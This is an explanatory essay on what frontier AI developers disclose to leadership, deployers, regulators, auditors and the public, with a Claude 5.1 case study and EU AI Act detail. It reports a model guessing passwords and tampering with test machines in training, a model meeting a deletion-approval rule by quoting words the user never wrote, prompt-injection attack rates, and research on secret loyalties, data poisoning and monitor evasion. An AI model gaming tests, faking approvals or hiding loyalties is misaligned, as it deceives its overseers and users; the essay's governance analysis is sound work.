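# What developers of general-purpose AI must disclose to their own leadership, to deployers, and to regulators and auditors

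## Background: who knows what about a general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text and other data, that can do many kinds of tasks and is used in many products. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. The company that trains a model is its developer, and the few companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier developers. Disclosure duties, some legal and some self-imposed, specify what a developer must tell other people about the dangers of its models and the precautions it takes.

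Nearly all knowledge about a general-purpose model starts out inside the company that develops it. The developer picks the training data, runs most of the tests, observes the model before anyone else can use it, and decides what to record. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. They argued that outsiders know too little about where the data comes from, how companies handle safety and security, what tests companies run before release, and what happens after release. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and independent parties check it.

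How much a check can achieve depends on the problem it has to catch. One such problem is corruption, the misuse of a position of trust for private ends, as when an executive hides a bad test result or an auditor goes easy on a client to keep the contract. Another is value drift, in which the company's conduct or the model's behaviour gradually departs from the aims stated for it. Drift can happen without anyone being at fault, and people inside the company may not notice it.

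### One model, from training to a hospital chatbot

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and blocks some work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available to vetted customers and allows more of it. A successor came out in November, but 5.1 is a good example because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for it runs to more than 200 pages and covers several things that went wrong.

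While a model trains, the developer saves snapshots of it at intervals and tests them. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, to see what the model can do when it seldom refuses. Fairly early in one training run for 5.1, staff noticed a flaw in some practice exercises that had the model operate a desktop computer. A few opened on a login screen but supplied no password, so training rewarded the model for guessing common ones such as "admin123". Anthropic then tested its models on similar tasks that had not shown the flaw in training, and every model guessed at passwords in every run. In about a fifth of runs, 5.1 also tampered with the test machine in more serious ways. When staff audited all the desktop exercises, they found that around half rewarded cheating or made it possible. Anthropic removed those from future training runs, but this does not change 5.1 itself. It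 published a summary in the system card and kept the exercises, the transcripts and the full audit inside the company.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before release or without any release. Anthropic's staff used 5.1 extensively in their own research and engineering before launch. Automated monitoring of that use found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model met this requirement by quoting words the user had never written. Such logs are probably the best evidence of how a model behaves in real work, and only the developer has them.

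Developers never release some of their models. Anthropic has one that it calls Model 2 and does not plan to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a description of it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic publishes system cards when it releases models, so an unreleased model gets none. The public learned of Model 2 from a report on the company's risks as a whole.

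A few outsiders get access before launch. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had ten business days of access to 5.1 with the model's reasoning visible. Anthropic also gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff, and METR drew on a further source that it could not disclose. This is much more than a customer gets, though much less than an employee has. On some points the public gets even less. One of Anthropic's warning thresholds is a sustained doubling, due to AI, in the pace of its own AI research. In September it reported no such doubling, but it had redacted many of the indicators behind that judgement from the public record. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that two months later METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. Because that estimate is so close to the threshold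 of 2, readers needed the redacted indicators to check Anthropic's judgement.

Anyone can read a model's system card on release day, but the developer chooses what goes into it. As an unusual check on that choice, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, access to many of the company's internal Slack channels and had it compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment section with what staff were telling each other. The review described the draft as accurate and candid but had reservations about selection, because the draft described one incident from outside testing and mentioned two related observations only in aggregate. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe those two, and that neither was as concerning as the one it had reported. The check was ingenious but not independent, since the reviewer was Anthropic's own model and read channels that Anthropic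 had opened to it.

A downstream provider is a business that builds its own AI product on another company's general-purpose model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, whether or not it built the system. One organisation can be both, like the hospital in *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, an EU training text for data protection officers, which builds a chatbot on a ready-made language model. The supplier is unlikely to give the hospital full access to the model's configuration, but the hospital remains responsible for the data processing it controls. It can read the system card and public guides such as Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, which includes advice on approvals and on tasks that stop too early. In Europe it can also expect the documentation that the EU AI Act requires, though the Act's minimum list does not include safety test results.

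The hospital could easily miss some of the information it needs. When Fable's filters flag a request, an older model may answer instead. In one test, attackers hid instructions in material that a coding agent would read, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 served 95% of the answered requests addressed to Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 and on none of the 369 that Fable handled itself. Attack material naturally sets off the filters, and in a similar test on desktop tasks only 10% of requests went to an older model, so the switch should happen less often in an ordinary chatbot. Still, a hospital that chose Fable for its resistance to attack would want to know about the switch, which is explained on page 85. The hospital, in turn, will learn things that Anthropic cannot easily see, such as which patients the chatbot misled.

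Other facts become public long after the event. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with the models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's August 2026 risk report. Roughly 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging, so even Anthropic presumably has incomplete knowledge of what happened.

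### What each audience has to decide

Executives decide whether to train a model further, release it, hold it back or withdraw it, and the board decides whether to let them. At Anthropic, a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, also has a say. Under a change Anthropic made in April 2026, the trust receives regular briefings, can request outside review of the company's risk reports, and approves the reviewers.

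A downstream provider chooses between this model and a competitor's and decides which safeguards to add. A deployer decides which tasks to give the model and how closely staff should supervise that work. Both may have legal duties that they cannot meet without information about the model, and *Recital 101 Transparency obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, part of the preamble to the EU AI Act, gives this as the reason for informing firms that build on a model. A regulator judges whether a company has broken a rule and whether to order a change. An auditor judges whether the company's claims are supported well enough to endorse. Members of the public decide whether to use the product, whether to seek redress if it harms them, and what to ask of their representatives.

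The same fact matters to each of them in a different way. On learning of the password guessing, an executive has to consider delaying the launch, and the hospital has to decide whether to give the model access to a screen with a login box. A regulator might ask why the developer's checks on its exercises missed the problem. (Anthropic's answer is that it had tried the exercises on older models, which were too weak to find the tricks, and had not gone back to old exercises after improving its checks.) A patient can do very little with the fact unless someone else has already acted on it.

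### Evaluations, audits, certificates and inspections

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely, which tends to make whoever did the checking look better. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Anyone with access to the model can run one, and Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations of 5.1. An audit is an outsider's check of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. By these definitions, Anthropic's "automated behavioral audit", in which one AI model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions, is an evaluation rather than an audit.

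METR's work on 5.1 falls short of an audit for a different reason. METR is an outsider and saw non-public information, but it stated that the work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, comes closer to an audit. Anthropic had argued in that report that its model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* traced the claim to its evidence and found that it rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members, which testing the model could not have revealed. Some outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators, now work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee, and they may do both kinds of work.

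A certificate is a signed statement that a product or company met a standard on a given date. The buyer doesn't have to read the evidence, which is useful but risky because the buyer then relies on the standard and the certifier's honesty. Certifiers need documents to work from, so *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, a 2023 proposal, matched the entries in a model's documentation to provisions of the EU's then-planned AI law.

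A government inspection differs from all of these in its legal force. European law, for example, lets a data protection authority demand "any information it requires for the performance of its tasks" and carry out audits itself. The authority's staff, in turn, are bound by professional secrecy. A developer can refuse an auditor's request, but a company that fails to give an authority information risks a penalty for that alone.

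### From model cards to risk reports

The documents grew out of a proposal by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* suggested that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. They had single-purpose models in mind, and their two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments. Researchers had recently found, only after the systems were in use, that commercial face recognition failed more often on darker-skinned women. A model card would therefore break down error rates by group, and by combinations such as age and race. It had nine sections, from the model's details and intended use to caveats and recommendations.

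The model card proposal was meant for several audiences, including developers, policymakers, organisations choosing a product, and people affected by a model's output, who might use the card to seek a remedy. It did not require companies to "reveal proprietary training techniques". The format spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 model cards and found that having one had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. However, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's output.

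A system card is a document published with a model that reports its tests, known risks and safeguards. OpenAI issued one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Model documentation has grown from two pages to more than 200 because a general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, including some its developer fears, while a smile detector has one intended use. Longer cards give more information but are harder for a hospital to use. Cards can also change after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 in June and two days later corrected several figures that carried the wrong model's name.

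A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when they reach a set level. Anthropic's dates from September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, the company promised in that version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. GovAI adds that such frameworks became a foundation for laws including California's SB 53. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year. Anyone looking for value drift by comparing the company's conduct with its framework would have to choose which version to use.

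A risk report is a company's periodic account of the risks from all its models, including those used only inside the company. In February 2026, Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months. The report covers protections, such as security against theft, as well as models, so it can catch failures like the contractor chats, which had little to do with any one model. Anthropic showed the passages redacted from its public *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) to its technical staff, an internal review team and METR, and asked both the team and METR whether the redactions were appropriate. In a later report, from 2026, Anthropic promises to give the full text to "some external reviewers" and ask them the same question. Other readers can at least learn whether someone who saw the full text objected to the redactions.

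The table sets the documents against their audiences. It follows Anthropic's practice and, for regulators and for documentation owed to downstream providers, EU law.

| Document | Executives and board | Downstream providers and deployers | Regulators | Auditors and outside evaluators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| System card | Public | Public | Public | Public | Public |
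| Risk report, published text | Public | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Risk report, redacted passages | Confidential | Not given | On request | Confidential, to chosen reviewers | Not given |
| Documentation for building on the model | Confidential or public | Available to firms that build on the model | On request | By agreement | Partly public, as developer guides |
| Technical documentation for authorities | Confidential | Not given | On request | By agreement | Not given |
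| Training audits, test transcripts, logs of internal use | Confidential | Selected findings, in the system card | On request | Confidential, in part, by agreement | Selected findings, in the system card |

"Confidential" in the executives' column means only that the document exists inside the company, not that anyone on the board has read it.

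## The arguments: why telling one audience is not enough

The case for disclosure duties starts with the fact that a developer knows more about the dangers of its model than the people the model might harm. The developer also earns money when they use it, and if something goes wrong, it bears some of the cost through lawsuits and lost customers, but rarely all of it. It therefore has a reason to share good news and withhold bad news. Outsiders can guess this but can't correct for it, because careful and careless companies can publish much the same assurances. As a result, careful companies get little credit for what they spend on safety.

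The California Report (Bommasani and colleagues) supports this argument with two histories. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while running campaigns to cast doubt on outside scientists who found the same. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry body, published a booklet that played down climate change, six months after a Stanford engineer had warned the institute's task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". These cases show that an industry can conceal such knowledge for decades. They don't show how often companies do this, because they were chosen for their lessons about concealment.

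An AI developer could keep a secret more easily than a cigarette maker could, because nobody outside the developer can count the mistakes of a model that only its own staff use. Doctors could count deaths without the tobacco industry's help, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers.

The California Report's remedy, "trust but verify", lets companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise. It relies on independent testers, whistleblowers and reports of harm from users to check the companies. Even an honest developer can disclose only what it knows, and thousands of outside researchers with different backgrounds would look for problems that its staff never thought of. Many companies' terms of service forbid such research, so the report recommends legal protection for it.

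*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) adds an argument about timing. A government that regulates a fast-changing technology early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives the government evidence to act on in the meantime. These arguments all support disclosure, but they don't settle who should receive it.

### One audience at a time

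A developer's leaders can act faster than deployers or regulators, because they can stop a launch the same afternoon. Telling only them may be enough when a fault is cheap to fix, but it isn't enough when the fix is expensive and nobody outside the company would know if they skipped it. Tobacco executives, for example, knew that smoking caused cancer and publicly denied it for decades.

Telling only customers is not enough either, although it does some good. A hospital that learns of a weakness can switch suppliers, and bad publicity may move a company that a private complaint would not. Bommasani and colleagues think public disclosure should often take priority, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot harm from a technology. But customers act mainly by choosing what to buy, which has little effect on a model that isn't for sale, and people who never bought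 the product can't opt out of its wider effects. Some facts, such as an unfixed way around the safeguards, are also too dangerous to send to every customer.

A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, but it may not be able to stop something quickly. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, makes this complaint about California's frontier AI law, arguing that a government that learns a catastrophe is imminent needs legal authority to respond. If only the regulator has the information, nobody else can tell whether it acted. The first American rule on cigarettes, in 1966, required one mild line on each packet after companies lobbied against stronger warnings, and weak federal rules then overrode efforts by the states.

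Regulators also have their own interests. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the US executive branch has "every incentive" to catch a model in government use that secretly favours its developer. The executive branch would presumably have much less incentive to expose a model that favours its own leaders.

An auditor can look more closely than a customer and may have more technical skill than a regulator, but can't order anyone to do anything. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to keep the company happy. Even unpaid outside assessors depend on the company's consent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the most extensive independent assessment so far, METR's study of Anthropic. The study's published version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check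 on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

Telling several audiences makes up for some of these gaps, because they can use each other's work. An auditor can find a false claim, a regulator can order a correction, and the public can watch whether they do. A company that wants to hide a result then has to tell a consistent story to people with different reasons to doubt it.

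### How corruption happens

Someone who acts corruptly usually wants to hide it. For example, a safety team might find, three weeks before launch, that a model gives dangerous help with some task. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch then asks for another test under easier conditions. The second result is better, and the system card leaves out the first, though every sentence in the card may be true.

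A customer cannot notice this. An auditor could, given a dated list of every test the company ran, and a regulator could demand that list. Someone on the safety team could tell either of them to look. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that many whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, and launching a model against the company's own safety policy may not be illegal. They suggest that lawmakers consider protecting a wider range of reports, and perhaps contractors as well as employees.

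An insider who changes the model itself is harder to catch. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar from the research group Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. Later work has concentrated on one way to do this, secret loyalties. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. That actor could be a state, a company or one of the developer's own executives.

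One route is data poisoning, the subject of Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026). Someone with access to the training data adds examples that teach the model to favour a particular person, perhaps only in certain situations. Ordinary tests don't include those situations, so the model passes. The company then gives it responsibilities, such as reviewing code or preparing data for its successor. Each new responsibility makes the model's loyalty more useful to that person, and the successor may inherit that loyalty.

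Narrow secret loyalties are feasible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with such loyalties, and auditors who could see only the models' outputs mostly missed them. Something similar apparently happened by accident in July 2025, when xAI's model Grok 4 was found to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called this unintended. A loyalty that could cause a catastrophe is more speculative. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that three conditions would have to hold at once, including that the beneficiary can train the model to be loyal.

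Disclosure can also fail to reveal secret loyalties, since an honest company could disclose everything it knows and still miss one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says that public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with open loyalties, such as instructions in a model's published rules, but that secret ones are designed to escape both. Whoever planted a secret loyalty may leave traces in the training data or in the records of who changed it, so an auditor who can see those has a better chance of finding it than one who can only question the model.

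*AI Integrity* (2026) says that insiders have legitimate access and knowledge of the system, but that each has only one person's access and expertise. Dividing up access should therefore help. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends strict limits on who can access the training process, with no exception for executives. It also advises governments to buy from several developers and to get their testing tools from someone other than the supplier.

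### How values drift

Suppose a company promises that a person will approve every large training run. As AI takes over the rest of the work, the approval becomes the slowest step. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so there is considerable pressure to remove such steps. Suppose a competitor then drops its own approval step. Managers at the first company make an exception for medium-sized runs, and a year later the company revises its policy to match what staff already do.

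Each time a company loosens its safety policy, someone can argue that competitors are no safer, so the change adds little risk. An auditor who checks the company against its current policy will find that it complies. Anyone who kept the old version can see the change if the company published it. Only someone with the internal record of decisions, such as a board member or an auditor who asks for it, can see unpublished exceptions.

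A model's behaviour can change even when the policy stays the same. A developer might add training tasks that reward conduct nobody wanted, as the faulty desktop exercises rewarded Claude for guessing passwords. If the company tests mainly for faults found in earlier versions, the new version could pass. Deployers may be the first to notice. A hospital could keep a few hundred real questions and test each new version on them before switching. It would see that the answers had changed but not why, while the developer has the training records but may not know that anything is wrong. If hospitals also reported harmful answers to a government body, as Bommasani and colleagues propose for AI harms in general, that body might find a pattern that no single hospital could see.

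### An unreleased model that does the research

A developer may use a model for its own research without selling it. Pistillo and colleagues collected figures from Anthropic on the extent of such use. In August 2026, AI led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means the AI did most of a task from a broad request while people supervised and approved the result. About 30,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, were working at any one time.

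Automated monitors on the company's most-used internal platform flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for possible harm. People reviewed about 50 of those, or at most about one in a million of all transcripts. This figure leaves out researchers who supervise agents during their own work, so it understates how much people see.

A system card would reveal little of this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. The report would cover any model that does sensitive internal work, such as AI research or preparing training data, whether or not customers can use it. Its contents would fall into four categories.

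| Category | Examples | Benefit | Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on AI research tasks; share of computing used by internal models | Outsiders can track how fast AI research is speeding up | Reveals strategy; may push competitors to race | Tell regulators first and the public later; publish only summary figures |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of training changes that an expert reviews | Outsiders can judge how large an accident could be | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism | Public summary, with details for trusted third parties |
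| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Experts can find weaknesses | Shows attackers, or a misaligned model, how to evade the safeguards | Publish general methods; send specifics through secure channels |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Outsiders can judge the risk from insiders | Embarrasses the company; gives competitors an excuse for equally weak rules | Public summary and confidential reviews |

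Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures that they think would place little burden on companies: the behaviours a developer watches for and how it plans to respond, how far its internal models differ from its public ones, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews.

Suppose the share of code changes reviewed by an expert falls from 80% to 20% in six months as an unreleased model takes over the coding. Executives will mostly notice that research is going faster. The board needs to know the figure and who approved the reduction in review, which the chief executive may not volunteer. A regulator can ask every developer for the same figure and demand an explanation from any developer whose figure is far from the others. An auditor can find out what counts as "reviewed", which could range from reading the code carefully to just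 clicking a button to approve it.

The hospital doesn't use the unreleased model, but the next version of its chatbot will come from that training process, so the hospital has reason to test the new version more thoroughly before switching. A less precise figure is enough for the public, as long as a journalist can compare it with what the company has promised about human control.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing review by planting flaws in the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. Apollo Research, which employs Pistillo and colleagues, has tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way, so it could gain work if governments required such tests. The researchers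 know of no published test of the human reviewers, the last defence when the monitors fail.

They also want governments to know how long people take to deal with a problem. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours. If an incident produced 5,000 flags at once, Anthropic's reviewers would need about two years to read them at their usual rate. The company could probably go faster in an emergency, but a regulator would want to know beforehand how much faster.

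A report on internal use is useful only if it is accurate, and Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders can hardly verify one without access to the models and systems. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published commitments create a record that others can later hold against them. This seems too optimistic. Such a record deters a company only if someone can eventually compare it with what happened inside, and in the tobacco case that took decades and extensive litigation.

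### Objections to wider disclosure

Developers worry, with some reason, about revealing trade secrets. For example, a competitor who learned what share of a developer's computing goes to internal research could infer that a new model is coming. Bommasani and colleagues reply that companies can safely publish whatever their competitors already know and give the rest to a government that can keep it secure. Charnock and colleagues add that a short delay before publication removes much of the information's commercial value. But for now, they leave developers to decide what to publish and what to share in private. A company could then withhold an embarrassing fact by calling it a trade secret, unless someone independent sees the full text.

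Disclosure can also help attackers. A detailed account of how a company monitors its agents would be useful to a thief, or to an agent trying to avoid the monitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore separate the methods that shape a model's behaviour, which are mostly safe to describe, from the specific safeguards that catch violations. But if a company keeps those safeguards secret from everyone, outsiders can't help find the holes in them. A METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security found several new vulnerabilities. The sensible course is to tell a few skilled people first and publish after the holes are fixed.

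I doubt there is an equally good answer to the worry about candour. Staff who expect outsiders to read their findings may write less down or avoid looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential reviews, which protect a company's reputation but, as they concede, don't stop a regulator from disliking what it reads. Requiring certain tests, as well as the disclosure of results, might be a better safeguard. A company could then no longer avoid bad news by not testing, though staff could still keep their frankest discussions out of writing.

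Some critics expect "transparency washing", in which companies file their reports and nothing changes. Bommasani and colleagues answer that governments should set clear standards and plan in advance how they will use the information. The choice of measure also matters, because a company can truthfully report that it has human reviewers even if they approve everything. A test with planted flaws would show how much the reviewers miss.

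Small firms could struggle with the paperwork. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come at the start and later reports to draw on documents that developers already produce. That would help a company that already writes 200-page system cards, but it would do little for a start-up. The usual solution is to exempt developers below a threshold, such as a certain amount of training compute or number of users. Any threshold will miss some small developer with a dangerous model, so Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to change both the cutoff and what it measures.

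Finally, the industry may capture its inspectors, who rely on it for information and sometimes for their next job. The pool of experts is small. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues) discloses in its author list that one contributor has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential reports. Nothing suggests wrongdoing, but people who expect to move between inspectors and developers may hesitate to criticize a future employer. Giving the same information to more than one inspector makes capture harder, especially if the inspectors have different sources of funding and the public can see what each concluded.

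## European Union law: what must be told to whom

Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, authorities can demand the most information about a general-purpose model, firms that build on the model are entitled to less, and the public is entitled to a summary of the training data. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce these rules.

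### Which developers, and since when

The duties fall on a model's "provider", the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name, wherever that company is based. In its guidelines, the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A hospital that trains such a model further on its own records seldom becomes a provider, because the extra training would have to take more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the hospital would only have to document its own changes.

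Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. This allows it to cover some small but dangerous models that a fixed cutoff would miss, provided someone notices them.

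Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights don't have to write the documentation for authorities and downstream providers. This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The package did not postpone the duties of model developers. A hospital is therefore already entitled to information about the model behind its chatbot, even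 if its own duties for a high-risk system start later.

### What each recipient gets

Every provider must write technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The minimum contents are in Annex XI of the Act (full text in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*). They include the model's intended tasks, architecture and size, the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, the data sources, and how much computing and energy the training used.

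The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the documentation for any general-purpose model to include "the results of its evaluation", but Annex XI lists evaluation results only for models with systemic risk. Since the annex is a minimum, the developer of a model without systemic risk should presumably supply its results too, but it could argue that the annex lists everything it must provide.

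Downstream providers should get their information without having to ask. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the model's intended tasks, permitted uses, release date, licence, architecture, size, input and output formats, the tools needed to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of its training data. A firm could build a working product from this information and still know little about how the model fails.

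Article 53 does require, more broadly, that the information give these firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The hospital could argue that a known weakness to hidden instructions is a limitation. The developer could reply that the same sentence protects its trade secrets. The article doesn't specify how serious a weakness must be before the developer has to disclose it.

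Article 53 does not require model developers to give information directly to an organisation that only uses a finished product. If the hospital had bought its chatbot instead of building it, it would depend on the vendor to pass on what the vendor had learned.

Developers must give the public a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used in training. Under the European Commission's template, they list the main data collections and describe other sources in narrative form. The summary may help a publisher find out whether a developer used its books, but it won't help a patient decide whether to trust a chatbot.

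*Article 55*, as published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four further duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The technical documentation for such a model must also cover the evaluation methods and results.

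None of this obliges the developer to use an outside tester. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, and across the whole sample developers usually assessed themselves. Six of the provisions were in binding law, and only two of those, Article 55 and an article of South Korea's AI law, required the company that built the model to evaluate it.

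Incident reports cover only serious incidents. The Act's definition, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model that guesses passwords in a test and harms nobody has not caused a serious incident under that definition. Many early signs of value drift would also harm nobody, so the AI Office would have to learn of them some other way.

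The definition also refers to the malfunction of an AI "system", meaning a finished product, while Article 55 deals with models. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't resolve this mismatch because it covers only the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, as the law firm Freshfields points out. The Commission has, however, published a reporting template for models with systemic risk. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

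### The Code of Practice

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that turns these duties into specific steps. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reported that many developers had signed, but that Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

The Act grants a presumption of conformity only to developers who follow European harmonised standards, meaning that the Commission assumes they comply unless it finds otherwise. Other developers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance, but the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) therefore overstate the benefit of signing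 the Code when they describe signatories as having this presumption.

The same chapter includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has a row for each fact and a box for each recipient. The table shows some of its rows.

| Item | AI Office (on request) | National authorities (on request) | Downstream providers (unprompted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range | Range |
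| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Computing used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Type and origin of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for key training choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
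| Hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |

Some of these choices are sensible, since the exact amount of computing would interest a competitor more than a hospital. The choice about the bias row is harder to defend, because a hospital with patients from many backgrounds has an obvious use for that information. The form also gives downstream providers less than Annex XII seems to require. The annex lists the "number of parameters", while the form offers a range whose top band is "more than 1 trillion". The form has no row for safety test results, which the Code handles in a separate chapter.

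A downstream provider can ask for more information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own legal duties. Signatories promise to supply this information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, though they may still withhold trade secrets. The hospital could ask, for example, how often an older model will answer in place of the one it chose, but it would have to know that such switches happen.

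Signatories must also keep old versions of their documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market. The AI Office could use these to detect drift by comparing what a developer wrote about its training choices in successive years. The comparison would depend on the quality of the entries, and the form recommends 200 words for the reasons behind all the key choices. Signatories also promise to protect the records from "unintended alterations", a phrase that describes accidental changes better than fraudulent ones.

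For models with systemic risk, the Code's Safety and Security chapter adds a Model Report, which the developer sends to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks assessed, the test results, the safeguards, and why the developer judged the remaining risk acceptable. This improves on the documentation form because the developer sends the report without being asked. The chapter also has rules on oversight by boards and management, and sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, from two to 15 days depending on the kind of harm.

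*Regulating AI Agents* describes the assessment behind such a report. The developer tests the model, works through scenarios in which it could cause harm, estimates how severe the harm would be, and monitors the model after release. According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), the tests must target specific risks and match the model's expected use, and the developer may have to run more extensive tests if a light one gives a worrying result.

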